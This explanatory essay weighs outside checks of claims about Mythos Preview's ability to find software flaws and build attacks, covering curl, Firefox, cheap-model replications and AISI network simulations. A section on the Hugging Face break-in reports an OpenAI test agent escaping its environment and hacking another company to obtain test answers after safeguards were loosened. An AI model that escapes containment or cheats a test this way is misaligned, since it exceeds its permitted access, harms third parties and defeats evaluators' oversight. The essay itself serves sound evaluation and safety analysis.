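A few months earlier, Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, had noticed that the ledger listed 245 withdrawn entries and only 202 fixed ones. Another 2,096 reports were still waiting for a fix. He questioned whether more than 90 percent of the findings could be real. But withdrawing a mistaken report takes less work than fixing a program, so withdrawals are probably overrepresented among the first cases to close. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes while the ledger listed 202, so outsiders could not tell which count to trust.

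### Why the model found so little in curl

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes what happened when someone with access to the model scanned curl for him. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. His team judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug, which left one real flaw of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing", although he added that he could judge only one program and that the model might do better on others.

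Stenberg's team had expected a long list. They overestimated AI, unlike the forecasters who underestimated its score on Cybench.

The results for Firefox and curl are compatible because the programs had different histories. Other AI tools had scanned curl over the previous eight to ten months and prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes, probably including fixes for a dozen or more security flaws. Firefox had been through years of conventional testing, but Mozilla built its current AI system for finding flaws only after Anthropic sent it a first batch of them in February 2026. Firefox is also a much larger program.

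A scanner's reports can look far less reliable when few real flaws are left. Suppose a scanner examines 1,000 suspicious places in each of two programs. In both, it finds half of the real flaws and wrongly reports a flaw in 0.4 percent of the places that have none.

| | Little previous AI scanning | Extensive previous AI scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws present | 100 | 2 |
| Real flaws reported | 50 | 1 |
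| False alarms | 3.6 | 4 |
| Share of reports that are real | 93% | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but they are close to what Anthropic's reviewers found across many projects and what Stenberg found in curl. The scanner is equally good in both cases.

The order of testing also affects how many flaws each tool reports. If a program has 100 flaws and one tool finds 60 percent of them, the next tool has only 40 left to find. A better tool that finds 90 percent of the flaws present would report 36 and look worse than the first. Stenberg acknowledges that earlier tools had more flaws to find in curl, and easier ones.

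Karpiniec (2026), in *Mythos and Legends*, also thinks the model found little because few flaws were left to find, but Stenberg expects many more to turn up. Later discoveries should settle this disagreement. If researchers later find many serious flaws in the version the model scanned, the model must have missed them.

### A fair sample of targets

Neither Firefox nor curl can show how the model performs on typical software, because nobody chose them at random. A fair test would have five steps:

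1. List the programs that matter, such as the 1,000 open-source projects that other software relies on most, and group them by how thoroughly people have already checked them.
2. Draw projects at random from each group before scanning any of them.
3. Give Mythos Preview, the best earlier model and a cheap open model the same version of the code, the same supporting software and the same budget.
4. Include some code with flaws that maintainers have already repaired, to measure false alarms.
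5. Ask maintainers to judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them, and publish every result, including the projects where a model found nothing.

Each group's result then needs to be weighted by its share of all projects. Suppose 5 percent of projects are like curl and yield one real flaw each, 25 percent yield five each, and 70 percent yield 20 each. The average is 15.3 flaws per project, but someone who tested only projects like curl would report an average of one.

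Nobody seems to have published such a test. Carlini and colleagues come closest with an internal test that ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about 1,000 open-source projects. At the two mildest of five severity levels, Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also reached the worst level, complete control of the program's behaviour, in ten cases, while Opus 4.6 never did. This is a much better comparison than one based on two famous programs, but Anthropic ran and graded the test, and giving each model the same number of runs doesn't ensure that they had the same budget.

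### Whether cheaper models could have done it

AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding flaws, challenged the idea that this work requires a restricted model. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that he gave eight small or cheap models the part of the FreeBSD operating system in which Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw. All eight noticed the flaw. Their answers varied much more on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One model explained it fully, and another declared the code secure.

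Sceptics cited these results widely, but *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that Fort had told the models where to look and given them hints. Finding a flaw in a piece of code that someone has already singled out is much easier than searching a whole codebase for one. Fort himself wrote that his tests did not show that open models could find and exploit such flaws on their own.

False alarms were also a problem. After a reader raised the issue, Fort gave six models both the flawed FreeBSD code and the repaired version, three times each. They reported a flaw in the flawed code all 18 times, but also in the repaired code 12 out of 18 times. At those rates, a scanner checking 1,000 pieces of code, one of them flawed, would raise about 666 false alarms and one correct one. One of the six models made no mistakes, so the problem doesn't affect every cheap model.

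In *System Over Model*, Fort then answered the objection about isolated code by scanning the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, with one of OpenAI's cheapest models. The scan produced hundreds of possible flaws. With help from other AI tools, his team reviewed the 30 to 40 that ranked highest and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer has confirmed at least one of them. The model fees for this and his related experiments came to less than $100. So a cheap model can find unknown bugs in a large program, but the scan doesn't show how many it missed. Fort expects his simple scanner to miss many of the more complex flaws his company has found elsewhere.

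Other replications also had mixed results. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that in tests by the security firm Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD finding in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 never did. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner with two open models on about 50 files. Both models seemed at first to miss the FreeBSD flaw, but a re-run cast doubt on whether they had.

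The developer who had added the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998 ran similar experiments, described in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). A smaller model that the developer hoped to run on an ordinary workstation couldn't complete the procedure, so they used a larger one on its maker's computers. Other models can evidently do part of what Anthropic advertised, but the claims that any model can do this and that only Mythos can are equally overstated.

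### From flaws to attacks

The best independent evidence on attacks comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It built a simulated company network that an attacker must complete 32 steps to fully control, and it estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

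In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would occur about a quarter of the time. The results on a second simulated network are better evidence of improvement, because the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one never did.

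These networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, and the model started with network access and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had called the two models equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 and that early version each finished AISI's 32-step test in 3 of 10 attempts.

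Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. The number of high and critical flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and people who search harder find more flaws with any model. Mozilla made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. It attributes the increase to both better models and its own better methods of using them, so its figures don't isolate the models' contribution either.

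### After the wider release

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

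Eighteen days before this release, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for such models. It may have solved the problem in that time or decided to accept more risk. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what standard the safeguards had to meet and how they performed against it.

Anthropic's warning concerned models without strong safeguards, so the release doesn't refute it. Critics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 had launched without causing a cyber catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but GPT-5.5 is weaker than Mythos Preview at building attacks, and Epoch AI was writing within months of GPT-5.5's launch. Restricting access had not worked perfectly either. Live Science reported in April that Anthropic was investigating claims that a small group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through another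 company's systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could exploit known flaws. It had loosened the safeguards that normally block hacking to see the models' full ability. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the test answers.

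The agent combined several weaknesses and carried out thousands of actions. In a separate post, OpenAI said it had added monitoring that assesses an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of individual steps. When Scientific American reported on the break-in, OpenAI had not given outside researchers enough information to fully assess how it had happened.

Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. It found no evidence of changes to the public models on its site but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data.

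The incident confirms that an AI agent can break into a real company's systems without a person directing the attack, which tests on simulated networks could not show. It doesn't show that a member of the public could do the same with a safeguarded model. It is only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview, because a different company made that model. Anthropic's April warning was mainly about people who would tell a model to attack something, whereas nobody told OpenAI's agent to attack Hugging Face.

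We also can't infer the models' exact ability from a successful break-in, because weak containment helped them. Stephen Casper of Harvard said OpenAI appeared not to have isolated or monitored the test particularly well. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI and cybersecurity at Meta, called this kind of testing normal and said the models had become powerful enough for failures in a test to affect real systems. Weak containment and more powerful models could both have contributed.

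People who disagree about whether the agent went "rogue" mostly accept the same facts. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says it did not, because it cheated to complete a task OpenAI had given it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits because the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, and hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. He does not claim that the system had developed malicious goals.

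OpenAI had meant to isolate the test environment, so the agent's escape supports Hobbhahn's description, but it is not evidence of malice. An evaluator would do better to avoid the word "malice" and ask what the agent's instructions prohibited and whether the agent ignored them.

### Missing facts, hasty generalisations and stakes

In April, outsiders lacked much of the information they needed to judge Anthropic's claims. Bruce Schneier and David Lie, in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* on Schneier on Security, compared the announcement to a highlight reel because outsiders couldn't see how often the model raised false alarms. They called for independent audits and for companies to publish overall performance figures.

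Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, since more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed. It published digital fingerprints of some of its findings so that readers could later check that it had not altered them. But it could have collected and released overall figures sooner, such as the share of false alarms in a random sample, without helping attackers.

Anthropic's policy allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details, so few fixes would have been visible ten days after the announcement even if all of Anthropic's claims were true. This delay misled at least one critic, a reader of Schneier's blog, who argued at that point that there was no evidence for the claims because large numbers of critical fixes had not appeared.

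Stenberg, Fort, Mozilla and AISI each stated the limits of their results, so missing information doesn't explain all the mistakes. Critics overgeneralised when they took curl as typical of all software, or equated recognising a flaw in isolated code with finding it in a whole operating system. Supporters also overgeneralised when they read 271 flaws as 271 working attacks, or took success in an undefended simulation as proof that no network was safe. Someone could test for bias directly by asking both camps, before anyone scans the next project, how many serious flaws the model will find in it.

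Anthropic's stake in the warning doesn't show which of its claims are false. The table shows how each fared when other people checked it.

| Claim | Main outside checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finds serious flaws | Mozilla, Stenberg, other maintainers | Supported, but the model overrates severity and may find little where other AI tools have already looked |
| Can build working attacks | AISI | Supported for weakly defended networks |
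| Far exceeds earlier models | AISI, Epoch AI | Supported for building attacks, unclear for finding flaws |
| General release without strong safeguards would be dangerous | None | Untested |

Few of the people who checked Anthropic's claims were entirely disinterested. Mozilla had early access to the model, and Anthropic engaged the security firms that reviewed its findings. Fort's company offers an alternative, so his concessions are more persuasive than his criticisms. He wrote that results of the kind Anthropic described were real, and that models like Mythos stood out from other models in the inventive part of building an attack. Mozilla also had little to gain from exaggerating the number of flaws in its own browser.

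To investigate the claim about general release, researchers can measure how often skilled people get past the safeguards on Fable 5 and similar models, and what they can then do that they could not do with older tools. Removing the safeguards and waiting to see what happens would be irresponsible.
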